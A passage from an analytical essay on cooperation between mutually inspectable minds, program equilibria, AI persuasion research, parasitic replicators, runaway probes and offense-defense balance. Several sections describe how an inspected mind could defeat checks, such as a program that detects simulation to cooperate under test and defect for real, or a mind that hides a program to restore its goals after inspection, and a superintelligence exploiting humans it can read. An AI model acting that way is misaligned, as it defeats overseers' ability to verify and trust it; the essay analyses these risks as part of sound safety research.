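If half the population are cooperators, *p* must be more than three times *q* for honesty to have an advantage. For example, if *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.1, cooperators average 0.42 and exploiters 0.37. If *q* rises to 0.2, both average 0.4.

The required ratio falls towards 2 as cooperators become more common, but it is 11 when they make up a tenth of the population. A lone cooperator can't do better than the exploiters around it, however well it reads them, because it has nobody to cooperate with. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, suggests that Gauthier's argument works only for a single agent joining a population of others who follow fixed rules. If everyone can choose, the share of cooperators changes as they do.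 With a ratio of 6, cooperators outdo exploiters once they exceed 20% of the population, but below that level they do worse and have a reason to stop cooperating. Two civilisations with equally readable minds could therefore end up one honest and the other dishonest, depending on the share of cooperators each began with.

Translucency may already influence human behaviour. Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, propose that it explains why people in experiments often cooperate when defecting would earn them more money. Digital minds could be far easier or far harder to read than people.

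### Programs that read each other

An agent can change its mind after another agent has seen its intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why anyone should expect another player to carry out a visible intention if that player would do better by ignoring it. The philosopher Peter Danielson avoided this problem by treating players as computer programs. A program's text can be the rule that determines its move, so another program can read the text to find out what it will do.

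*Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) developed this idea into a theory of games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's. The simplest program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it in Gauthier's game, each gets 2/3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the first player gets at most 1/3, so neither has a reason to switch. They cooperate even though they will never meet again and nobody will punish a cheat.

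This program is too strict to be much use among strangers, because it defects against a program that differs from it by a single blank space. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a more tolerant program by Caspar Oesterheld. With a small probability, such as 1%, it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates unconditionally, on average after about 100 levels. Every program above it in the chain then cooperates too. Against this program, one that always defects gets a payoff of 1 in 1% of games and 1/3 in the rest, an average of 0.34.

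Without the random step, such programs can get stuck. If one is written to match the other's move and the other is written to do the opposite, neither may ever move. Even with the random step, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that programs which rely on simulation can't achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's theory unless they share a source of random numbers.

Some of those outcomes are also very unfair. A's program could offer to cooperate with slightly more than 50% probability and exploit B otherwise, and defect if B's program refuses. B averages slightly more than the 1/3 it would get by refusing, so it accepts, and A averages about 5/6. B can see the exploitation by reading A's program, but it still can't do any better against it.

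A being that trusts everyone does even worse when others can read its mind. One of Danielson's most successful programs cooperates only with programs whose cooperation depends on its own, and it exploits those that cooperate unconditionally. A visibly kind being is safe among such minds only if they can also see that exploiting it would provoke a response.

### Secrets that are also weaknesses

Two minds that hide their strength from each other can end up in a war that neither wants. Letting each other inspect them might prevent the war, but it may also reveal more than their strength.

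DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example in which two countries dispute some territory. The second country knows whether its army is strong or weak, and its defences have a weak point in one of two places. If the first country would gain 10 by attacking the weak point and lose 15 by attacking the wrong place, a guess would lose it 2.5 on average, so it attacks neither. But if the first country's inspectors visit to assess the army, they will also learn where the weak point is, and a sneak attack becomes worthwhile. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection, even though its rival might then underestimate it and start a war.

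DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure. Each side commits to revealing its secrets and carrying out an agreed bargain, but only if the other side has made a matching commitment. Here the bargain would divide the territory and rule out an attack on the weak point. If the other side's commitment doesn't match, the first side reveals nothing and adopts a policy that punishes the other side. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents able to make such commitments can reach any efficient outcome, meaning one where no agent could do better without another doing worse, as long as each agent gets at least what it could secure while the others punished it.

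Two such commitments could wait for each other forever, so the working version uses simulation with a random chance of stopping, like Oesterheld's program. It also has to prevent programs from detecting how deep in the chain of simulations they are. A program that could detect it was in a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game. Hiding this from a few lines of code is easy, but a superintelligence might notice that its surroundings were too simple to be real.

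### Proving that the code shown is the code that runs

Tennenholtz's programs run on a computer that both players share, so neither player can read one program and then face a different one. Two civilisations at different stars have no such computer. One could send the other an honest mind to inspect while a different mind commanded its fleet. Even if the mind it sent were a true copy of the one in command, it might alter the original the next day, or keep other versions switched off until it needed them.

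A digital signature on the code wouldn't solve this, because it can show who sent a file and that nobody changed it on the way, but not which file controls the weapons. The inspector would need access to the machines and some assurance that there were no others, which would be hard to get if the other being had a whole solar system to hide them in. Even a successor that both sides built together would protect only what they handed over to it.

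Inspection is also dangerous for the mind that allows it, because its code can contain secrets as well as rules of conduct. DiGiovanni and Clifton would have copies of the minds inspect each other in a sealed box, which erases its contents if either copy tries to send out more than its commitments allow. This would largely protect secrets if neither side had bugged the box. DiGiovanni and Clifton admit that no current institution or AI system has the transparency their scheme requires.

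A mind that inspects another must also understand what it reads. The other mind's rules may be spread across billions of numbers in a neural network and not written down anywhere as rules. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had planned for it. Testing a copy of the mind can also fail to reveal rare behavior. If the copy would betray its partner in one situation out of a million, a thousand randomly chosen tests would miss this 99.9% of the time.

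Minds may still be able to cooperate when inspecting each other takes computing time. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* proves that a wide range of outcomes can be stable even when players' payoffs fall as their programs use more computing time. An inspector can also refuse to deal with any mind it can't understand. Honest minds would then have a reason to make themselves easy to understand, or to leave important decisions to a simpler program that others could check.

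### Whether liars or detectors gain more from intelligence

Greater intelligence makes minds better at both lying and detecting lies. A more intelligent detector can check more statements against each other. Ten statements make 45 pairs that might contradict each other, and a hundred make 4,950. True statements are consistent without effort, but a liar has to keep its story consistent with itself and with everything the detector can find out elsewhere.

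The liar also has advantages. It can study the detector's methods beforehand and needs to find only one gap in them. It may not even have to lie during the inspection if it has made itself sincerely trustworthy beforehand and hidden a program that will restore its old goals afterward.

Which effect is larger probably depends on how the minds came to exist. Beings that design themselves for inspection could make deception very difficult, because a mind that was hard to read would attract suspicion. If minds grow out of evolution or training, with structures that even they don't understand, liars can hide their motives much more easily. There is no evidence from anything close to a superintelligence to settle the question.

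Detectors also need to be much better when a single betrayal can do great damage. In Gauthier's game, a victim of exploitation gets 0. If it instead lost 100, because the exploiter destroyed most of what it had, *p* would have to be more than 303 times *q* for cooperators to do better in a population that was half cooperative. If 99% of the population were cooperators, the required ratio would be only about 5. Where exploiters are common, honest minds could lower the stakes by trading in instalments too small to be worth a betrayal, but some goods, such as control of a planet's defences, can't be delivered in parts.

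### When only one mind can read the other

A superintelligence might read a human mind easily while remaining unreadable to the human. Suppose the human is an honest cooperator who can't tell whether the superintelligence is one too. Whenever the human trusts it, the superintelligence gets a payoff of 2/3 by cooperating and 1 by exploiting. Being honest doesn't make the human more likely to trust it, so the superintelligence does better by exploiting. If the human foresees this and refuses to deal, both get only 1/3.

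Being unreadable therefore hurts the superintelligence if it wants the human's cooperation. It might be able to offer a guarantee that a weaker mind can check, since checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, a human might check a short program that releases payment from a locked store without understanding anything else about the mind that wrote it. People could also ask a rival superintelligence to inspect the first, if they had some reason to think the two weren't working together.

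These remedies do not work against a superintelligence that does not need human cooperation. Gauthier's exploiters suffer because others exclude them from agreements, but the shepherd in Plato's story takes a kingdom without any agreement with the king. A being that can take what it wants in this way has no reason to care whether its victims trust it.

One-way inspection also weakens a human in an honest negotiation. Suppose a human would sell something for as little as 10, and it is worth 100 to a superintelligence. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle on 50. If only the superintelligence can see the human's limit, it can offer 11 and refuse to go higher, and the human may still be pleased with the price.

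### AI persuasion against human experts

Some evidence about unequal pairs comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI that argued for the position, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell people whether their partner was human. They measured each change in agreement against a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

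The human persuaders included members of the public, the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them in advance, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | Further points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
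| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

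Speed seems to explain most of the AI's advantage. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. The relationship was weaker when the researchers counted only accurate claims.

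The people in the study were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. This is worrying for any plan that relies on a weaker mind's sense of whom to trust, even though these AIs were far from superintelligent.

The effects were modest and mostly temporary. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. All the conversations were in text, between strangers, and with paid volunteers who had little at stake. A superintelligence might also tailor its arguments to what it could read in its target's mind. The evidence on whether tailoring makes present AI systems more persuasive is mixed. *Evaluating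 Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only small effects.

### What separates persuasion from deception

Persuasion can work using only true statements, while deception has to leave its target with a false belief. The AIs in the study made some false claims, but counting them can't distinguish mistakes from attempts to deceive.

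Even purely truthful persuasion can bypass someone's judgement if it would have worked just as well for the opposite conclusion. The study can't show whether the AI's method would have done so, because every persuader argued for the same side of each issue. But accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, so the method may depend little on accuracy. To protect themselves, participants would have had to check each claim, and the AI made a new one about every 23 seconds.

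## Predators without sentience or reason

Threats, bargains and arguments work by giving another mind a reason to act differently, so they have no effect on a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. A worm will keep copying itself even if the next copy will crash the network it needs.

### Sentience and responsiveness to incentives

A predator that feels nothing can still respond to incentives. Sentience and responsiveness to incentives are separate properties, and a being can have both, either one alone, or neither. A being is sentient if it has experiences, such as pain. It responds to incentives if it tends to avoid acts from which it expects to lose more than it gains.

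| | Responds to incentives | Doesn't respond to incentives |
|---|---|---|
| **Sentient** | A bank robber who weighs the chance of arrest | A dog in the late stages of rabies |
| **Not sentient** | A chess program | A computer worm |

Deterrence requires only that a predator predict the results of its acts and rank them. As far as anyone knows, a chess program feels nothing when it loses a piece, but it won't take a pawn if doing so would lose its queen, so its opponent can protect the pawn just by being ready to recapture. Rivals could therefore deter a superintelligence with no inner life, or trade with it, as easily as a sentient one. Sentience alone is not enough for deterrence, since a rabid dog can suffer but may still attack someone who is pointing a gun at it.

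Arguments from rational self-interest therefore apply to the robber and the chess program but not to the dog or the worm. A planner can also make itself immune to these arguments, as an extortionist does when it binds itself to carry out a threat whatever happens.

A computer worm has no desires to satisfy, so its gain from harming its victims is more copies of itself. It is a replicator, something that copies itself or gets others to copy it, and whose copies can differ in how well they spread. A parasite is a replicator that uses another's copying machinery or resources without contributing its share.

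A population of replicators can respond to incentives even when none of its members do. When Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits, the virus killed nearly every rabbit it infected. Within a few years milder strains had become the most common, because rabbits that lived longer infected more others. The result resembles the restraint of Olson's stationary bandit, but it arose through selection rather than foresight, and only after a great many rabbits had died. Selection can also work against the defender. A drug that kills most of a population of bacteria leaves the resistant ones with more room to multiply.

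### How copying produces parasites

*Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites* (Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson, 2017) argues that any evolving population of replicators will acquire parasites and never permanently get rid of them. The simplest replicator it considers is a molecule with two parts. One is the code for a copier, the machinery that copies the molecule. The other is a recognition signal, which the copier has to find before it will copy anything. The signal is usually much shorter than the code.

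1. Copying is never perfect, and some errors delete part of the code for the copier.
2. The shortened molecule can't produce a working copier, but it still carries the signal, so copiers that its neighbours produce will copy it.
3. Copying a shorter molecule takes less time and material, so the parasite multiplies faster than the complete molecules do.
4. If all the molecules mix freely, the parasites crowd out the complete ones until nothing produces copiers, and the whole population dies out. If the molecules live in separate compartments, hosts and parasites can both persist.

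A copier that accepted only molecules with the entire code intact would prevent this, because a molecule that lost any of the code would leave no copies. But checking the entire code uses resources and brings no benefit while there are no parasites. Variants with a laxer check will therefore outcompete those that check everything, and the next deletion can spread.

Koonin and colleagues also put this into equations. Let *q* be how many times faster the parasite copies than its host, *e* the strength of the host's defence, and *c* the defence's relative cost. The defence divides the parasite's copying rate by 1 + *e* and the host's own rate by 1 + *ce*. If hosts and parasites decay equally fast, a few parasites that enter a settled population will die out only when

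(1 + *e*) ÷ (1 + *ce*) > *q*.

Suppose the parasite copies twice as fast as the host and *c* is 0.1. Then *e* must be more than 1.25, and a defence of that strength slows the host's copying by about 11%. The left-hand side stays below 10 however large *e* becomes, so no defence of this kind can keep out a parasite that copies ten times as fast as its host.

Once the parasites are gone, a host that drops the defence copies itself 12.5% faster than its neighbours. If its descendants kept that advantage in every generation, they would grow from one in a million to half the population in fewer than 120 generations. The population would then be vulnerable to parasites again.

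### Parasites in nature and in software

Living things fit the argument well. Most environments contain 10 to 100 virus particles for every cell. According to Koonin and colleagues, sequences from viruses and other semi-independent genetic elements make up at least half of the DNA of vertebrates and up to 90% in plants. The only cells that seem to have no genetic parasites are some bacteria with very small genomes, which are themselves parasites or live in partnership with another organism.

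Microbes also lose defence genes significantly more often than genes with other functions. Defence can harm a microbe by attacking its own cell and by keeping out useful genes. In *Inevitability of Genetic Parasites*, Iranzo, Puigbo and colleagues (2016) estimated how much DNA microbes must exchange to avoid Muller's ratchet, the steady build-up of harmful mutations in lineages that never take in genes from outside. Their results suggest that microbes can't reduce this exchange enough to purge their parasites without accumulating harmful mutations. A digital civilisation could face a similar choice if it depended on importing software from its neighbours.

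The biologist Sol Spiegelman produced in the laboratory something close to the simplest possible parasite. He and his colleagues put a virus's RNA in test tubes and supplied the enzyme that copies it. The RNA no longer had to carry the code for that enzyme, and it lost most of its length over repeated copying. Viroids, a natural equivalent, are small pieces of RNA that cause disease in plants, code for no proteins and rely entirely on the plant's machinery.

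Parasites also evolve in software. Around 1990 the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs competed for memory and processor time. He started it with a self-copying program of 80 instructions and set the system to introduce random errors. Programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the copying routine and ran a neighbour's instead. Some hosts then evolved resistance. Others became parasites on the parasites and used their processor time to copy themselves.

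Ray wrote only the ancestor, so Tierra is good evidence that parasites don't need a designer or biochemistry. But he introduced the errors deliberately and gave the programs no way to check their copies, so we can't infer from Tierra what would happen in a system whose designers had tried to prevent parasites.

### Whether energy or foresight matters more

Part of Koonin and colleagues' argument is that perfect checking must always use energy. A check has to clear its memory before the next comparison, and by Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information uses at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature.

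The minimum is extremely small, however. For a check that stores 256 bits at room temperature, it is

256 × (1.38 × 10^−23) × 293 × ln 2 ≈ 7 × 10^−19 joules,

which is about the energy of two photons of green light. Koonin and colleagues acknowledge that all known systems use many orders of magnitude more than the minimum.

Eric van Nimwegen, who refereed the paper, accepted its evolutionary argument but thought the thermodynamics had nothing to do with it. He pointed out that replicators live by using up energy, and can copy themselves as accurately as the energy they use allows. The bacterium *E. coli* makes a copying error in only about one division in a thousand. He also suggested that well-defended organisms might persist indefinitely alongside badly defended ones, whose parasites would keep the defence useful. Koonin and colleagues replied that energy is limited in any real system and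 that there was no evidence such a mixture was plausible.

Van Nimwegen seems right about the physics. Saving two photons is too small a benefit to explain why a civilisation would stop checking for parasites. The argument depends much more on the fact that selection eliminates defences that bring no benefit now, even if the lineage will need them later.

### What changes when someone designs the replicator

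A planner can keep a defence that selection would discard. A town that hasn't had a serious fire for years still pays for a fire engine, because people there know what fires do. A civilisation that understood parasites could likewise keep checking for them long after the last one had gone.

Competition can undermine this advantage. If many groups are racing to expand and the careful ones grow 12.5% more slowly, the careless ones will soon outnumber them, even if everyone understands the danger. The size of the slowdown therefore matters a great deal. If a check slowed copying by only one part in a billion, the takeover that needed fewer than 120 generations would need about 14 billion.

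Digital checks can take very little extra computation or storage. A program can reduce code of any length to a fingerprint, a number of, say, 256 bits that will almost certainly change if any part of the code does. Before switching on its offspring, a machine can compute the fingerprint of the offspring's code and compare it with the correct one. It has to read the whole code to do this, but copying the code requires that anyway. It doesn't have to store a second complete code for comparison, whereas a perfect check in the simplest version of Koonin and colleagues' model does.

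Such a check could make undetected copying errors extremely rare. In 1983 the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman warned that self-replicating space probes could convert the Galaxy into about 10^47 copies of themselves, which would then cannibalise each other. The chance that a random change leaves a 256-bit fingerprint unchanged is about one in 10^77. Even if each of those 10^47 copies contained an error, the chance that the check would miss even one would be about one in 10^30.

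*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) supports the same conclusion by comparing probe replication to cell division. Exploring the Galaxy would take roughly 100 billion replications, about one per star. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. Wiley argues that even if engineers did no better than evolution at preventing cancer, the risk of a cancerous probe should be about 1/100,000th of one person's risk of cancer.

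The comparison is too optimistic in two ways. It allows for only one replication per star, but a machine that also built industry or habitats might copy itself a million times in each system. That would make 10^17 replications, about as many as in ten human lifetimes, over which at least one cancer would be quite likely. A human cancer also dies with its victim, whereas a cancerous probe could keep spreading and evolving for as long as it found material. Wiley is still right that engineers can do much better than cells.

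Designers can also add defences that don't depend on accurate copying. Ellery and Eiben's *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* proposes several layers of protection for self-copying machines on the Moon. If each machine made two offspring, 13 generations would produce about two million machines. They would need sodium and chlorine, which are scarce on the Moon, so people could stop them from multiplying by withholding shipments from Earth. They would also need metals such as tungsten and cobalt from a central supply at the lunar south pole. Their neural networks would be fixed so that they couldn't learn new behaviour. They could receive messages but not send them to each other.

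These layers depend on someone controlling the supplies. The salt method wouldn't work on Mars, and central supplies become a bottleneck as the machines multiply. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) identifies error correction as the only one of the main safeguards suited to an interstellar probe, which has to get its supplies from whatever it finds.

### What the checks would miss

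Checking copies for errors does not stop a replicator that someone designed to prey on others. Wiley mentions that a malevolent civilisation might deliberately release a cancerous probe, but sets this possibility aside because neither side in the debate about mutation had it in mind. An account of predation has to include it. Good error correction would even make such a weapon more durable, because it would keep the weapon's descendants from mutating into something harmless.

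A check can also be badly designed. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that checked whether each computer was already infected. He worried that administrators would protect their machines by faking a positive result, so he had the worm install another copy one time in seven even when the check was positive. This rate was far too high, and copies accumulated until thousands of computers slowed down or stopped. The mistake was in the original worm, and every copy repeated it without mutation. A court later convicted Morris, which might deter other people from releasing worms, although the threat of punishment could not have deterred the worm itself.

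Another weakness is that a fingerprint covers only the code. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) points out that machines cut, weigh and weld with limited accuracy, so a probe can build a slightly faulty successor, which then builds a worse one, without any change to the software. Most such lineages would probably break down before they became dangerous, but the faults could also affect the equipment that does the checking. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, suggests precise measurement and calibration to prevent this decline.

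Ellery also recommends limiting the number of generations. Most human cells have a similar limit, stopping after about 50 divisions because telomeres, the caps on the ends of their chromosomes, get shorter each time. But in earlier work on replicating machines, he found that such counters are vulnerable to runaway replication, as in cancer. Between 85% and 90% of human tumours produce telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the caps, and most of the others lengthen them in another way.

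Even a working generation counter would place almost no limit on the number of probes if it were set high enough for them to cross a galaxy. Fifty doublings are enough to turn one cell into about 10^15, and probes that travel ten light years per generation would need 10,000 generations to cross a galaxy 100,000 light years wide.

These failures are most dangerous in lineages that nobody watches. If a fault appears 10,000 light years from home, the news takes at least 10,000 years to arrive, and any remedy takes at least as long to get there. Once a machine has lost its error check but can still reproduce, nothing catches later errors in its descendants, and selection favours whichever of them copy fastest. The argument about parasites then applies to these machines as fully as to molecules.

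Wiley replies that an advanced civilisation's probes would be more intelligent than humans and would notice if their offspring were dangerously abnormal. He proposes that if we can't imagine a cancer scenario happening to a group of brilliant and wise humans exploring the galaxy, we should dismiss it for probes too. Greater intelligence would help against accidental mutation, but a probe intelligent enough to judge its offspring can also plan, and it might have its own reasons to prey on others.

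### Probes that prey on other probes

Several astronomers and physicists have modelled predatory probes while trying to solve the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy old enough for their probes to have filled it. One suggested solution is that some probes mutate and start consuming the others, which keeps the total number low.

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested this with a simulation of a connected network of stars in the region of the Galaxy most suitable for life. At each star, the model uses the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to describe predators and prey such as foxes and rabbits. If *x* is the number of prey and *y* the number of predators, the basic version is

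d*x*/d*t* = *αx* − *βxy*

d*y*/d*t* = *δxy* − *γy*.

Here *α* is the prey's growth rate, *β* is the rate at which predators eat prey, *δ* is how much eating prey adds to the predators' numbers, and *γ* is the predators' death rate. Forgan also limits how many probes each star can support and lets probes move between stars.

The populations sometimes rise and fall in cycles and sometimes settle at fixed levels. The outcome depends sensitively on the birth and death rates, the limit at each star, and the flow of probes between stars. In either case, large numbers of prey can persist throughout the Galaxy, though fewer than it could support without predators. Forgan therefore rejects predation as a solution to the paradox.

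The prey survive in this model because the predators need them. When prey become scarce, the predators starve and the remaining prey recover. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, object that probes are unlike foxes, which can't live on grass. A probe that had begun to consume other probes could probably still mine asteroids as well. They therefore let the predators grow on raw material, at a rate *A*, and let a small fraction *B* of the prey turn into predators:

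d*x*/d*t* = *αx* − *βxy* − *Bx*

d*y*/d*t* = *δxy* − *γy* + *Ay* + *Bx*.

In the main example, *α* is 1, *β* is 0.5, *γ* is 0.2, *δ* is 0.1, *A* is 0.95 and *B* is 0.01. The predators grow at a rate of 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75 even without prey. The original probes grow at a rate of 0.99 − 0.5*y*, where *y* is the predator population, so they decline whenever *y* is above 1.98. Since the predators keep multiplying, they soon pass that level for good, and the originals die out. They also die out if *B* is zero, so a single past mutation is enough. This outcome requires only that predators can grow on raw material faster than they die.

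Chen and colleagues agree with Forgan that predation doesn't solve the Fermi paradox, because the mutants fill the Galaxy about as fast as the originals would have. But the victims survive in only one of the two models. Chen and colleagues' assumption about food seems more realistic, since a mutation that damaged a probe's ability to recognise its own kind wouldn't usually damage its ability to use ordinary rock.

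However, their equations leave out distance. Wiley notes that predators have to catch their prey, and one probe can't easily chase another through interstellar space at a tenth of the speed of light. The original probes spread outwards as fast as they can. A mutant starts later, and its offspring must also stop to replicate, so they can't overtake the originals in every direction at once. Some originals could therefore survive at the edge of the expansion, but in a finite galaxy they would eventually run out of new stars, and the predators could catch up.

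Neither model is based on data. Both use illustrative numbers and fixed rates, although real prey might evolve defences. Chen and colleagues also expect new mutants to replace the old ones repeatedly. Predation among probes might not harm anyone if no probe is sentient, but it endangers others if the probes carry or protect minds, or if whatever consumes a probe will also consume an inhabited world.

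Chen and colleagues advise engineers against including a code that shuts a probe down when it mutates too much to recognise the others as its own kind. Linking recognition to feeding, they argue, might make it more likely that a mutant eats only the original probes. The probe population would then go through cycles instead of growing exponentially. The advice is sensible for someone who wants as many probes as possible and doesn't mind what they have become. Anyone who might be eaten should prefer the shutdown code, provided that it usually works. Even if it failed in the way they describe, the original probes would survive in their model.

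### Runaway machines and rogue processes

The best-known runaway replicator is grey goo, a swarm of microscopic machines that turns everything on Earth into copies of itself. A swarm that started from one machine weighing a trillionth of a gram would need about 100 doublings to match the roughly 10^15 kilograms of living matter on Earth. At one doubling a day, this would take just over three months, and ten days before the end the swarm would be only about a thousandth of its final size.

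But such growth would be hard to hide. Ellery cites a 2001 estimate by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas that runaway replication would warm the Earth by at least 4°C within two years. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, add that real replicators would probably wear out or suffer damage after a finite number of copies. Foresight's *Self-replicating machines and risk* argues that self-replication is a poor guide to whether a machine could begin runaway replication or fall under someone else's control. The materials it can use matter more, since a machine that needs purified chemicals from a factory stops when it no longer receives them.

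A superintelligence could also have a runaway replicator inside it. If it ran billions of programs that could copy themselves, one whose limit on copying was damaged could spread through its memory as a tumour spreads through a body. Unlike the servants that the paperclip maker fears, such a program needs no goals or plan. Cancer cells don't plan either, but selection among them favours those that have lost their repair mechanisms and no longer respond to signals to die. They keep multiplying even though they will die with the body.

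Ellery attributes about 30% of deaths in developed countries to cancer, despite the defences our cells have evolved. Unlike a person with cancer, a digital mind could erase itself and restart from a clean backup. But it would first have to find a backup made before the fault appeared, using a search process that was also free of the fault.

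## Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage

A civilisation that any one member could destroy would be vulnerable in the way a body is vulnerable to cancer, which can start from a single cell. Its survival would depend on how much damage the worst attacker could do and how reliably defences stopped that attacker.

### The destructive power of one attacker

In 2002 Sandberg used rough guesses to show how the destructive power of individuals had grown. A medieval killer might have claimed about ten victims, and a gunman around 1900 might have killed a few tens before someone stopped him. By 2002 one or a few people could kill a few thousand. Sandberg put the increase at "maybe a hundredfold", while the population had grown about sixfold.

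These figures are very rough. A rise from tens of victims to thousands fits the century before 2002, but the population grew only about fourfold in that time, and it grew sixfold only if we count from about 1800. Each death toll is also either a guess or a single extreme case. Taken at face value, the figures imply that the share of humanity one attacker could kill rose about 17-fold in a century, and at that rate it would reach everyone in a little over five centuries. A forecast built on two guesses is unreliable, but five centuries is a short time for beings that may live for thousands of years.

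In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, nothing reliably makes states cooperate, and people have the usual wide range of human motives. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for more than a decade.

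In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a bomb out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, even if they were certain to be caught and whatever the penalty. In a world of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people.

Making people kinder would help less than one might expect. Suppose we don't know how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a new weapon, and the number is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on. The risk is then proportional to the logarithm of the number of willing attackers. Halving that number from 8,000 to 4,000 lowers its logarithm from 3.90 to 3.60, which reduces the risk by about 8%. This agrees with Bostrom's estimate of 5% or 10%. He makes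 an exception for re-engineering human nature everywhere. Posthumans might be able to do this, but they would have to change everyone.

Some of the technologies Bostrom calls "black balls" could cause catastrophe even if nobody had unusual motives. A weapon that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first could tempt ordinary governments to attack, and billions of people could ruin a planet through small acts that each benefit the person who does them.

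Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. He writes in a blog post, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more harm, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also warns that policies designed around extreme and unlikely cases may go badly. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok 2023) argues from the historical record, in which death rates from conflict show no obvious long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that death rates don't measure how easy it is to attack. Nuclear weapons made cities much easier to destroy, but fear of them may have prevented wars.

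Another sceptical post, *a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, compares these fears to predictions that the world would collapse when oil ran short. Expensive oil encouraged people to find more or use less, and frequent attacks would likewise encourage them to spend more on defence. This is a good reason to expect societies to adapt to burglary, fraud and even the occasional loss of a city, but they can't adapt after an attack that leaves no survivors.

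The historical evidence has a related weakness. Any civilisation that can look back on its past has not yet invented a technology that destroyed it, however common such technologies are among possible inventions. But smaller disasters would still appear in the record, so Hanson is right to ask whether they are getting worse.

### Ten attempts a year

Suppose a civilisation has a billion minds, and each has a one in 100 million chance per year of attempting an attack that would end it. These minds are very peaceful by ordinary standards, but together they make an average of ten attempts a year. If the defence stops 99.9% of attempts, one will succeed after about a century on average.

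Over a million years there would be

10^9 × 10^−8 × 10^6 = 10^7 attempts,

so for fewer than one expected success, defence may fail no more than once in ten million attempts. Even that is not very safe. When the expected number of successes is exactly one, the chance of at least one is about 63%. To have a 99% chance of lasting the million years, the civilisation would need a defence that failed only once in a billion attempts.

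One persistent attacker could also make many attempts, particularly if it could copy itself. Bostrom notes that one attack could give other people the idea, so attempts might come in waves.

Suppose a defender faces ten attacks a year and has seven layers of protection, each of which misses one attack in ten. If the layers fail independently, only one attack in ten million gets through all seven, or about one in a million years. But if all the layers run on the same software, and one attack in 100,000 exploits a flaw that disables them together, about 100 attacks would succeed in that time. Adding an eighth layer on the same software would make almost no difference.

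An average failure rate can also be misleading when nobody knows how good the defence is. Suppose there is a 99% chance that it is perfect, and a 1% chance that it has a permanent flaw that lets through one attack in a thousand. The average failure rate is one in 100,000, which is 100 times the original target, yet the civilisation has a 99% chance of surviving the whole million years. If the flaw exists, the civilisation will probably end within a few centuries. Finding out early whether there is a flaw would therefore help it more than later improving a defence that already works.

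### When both sides spend more

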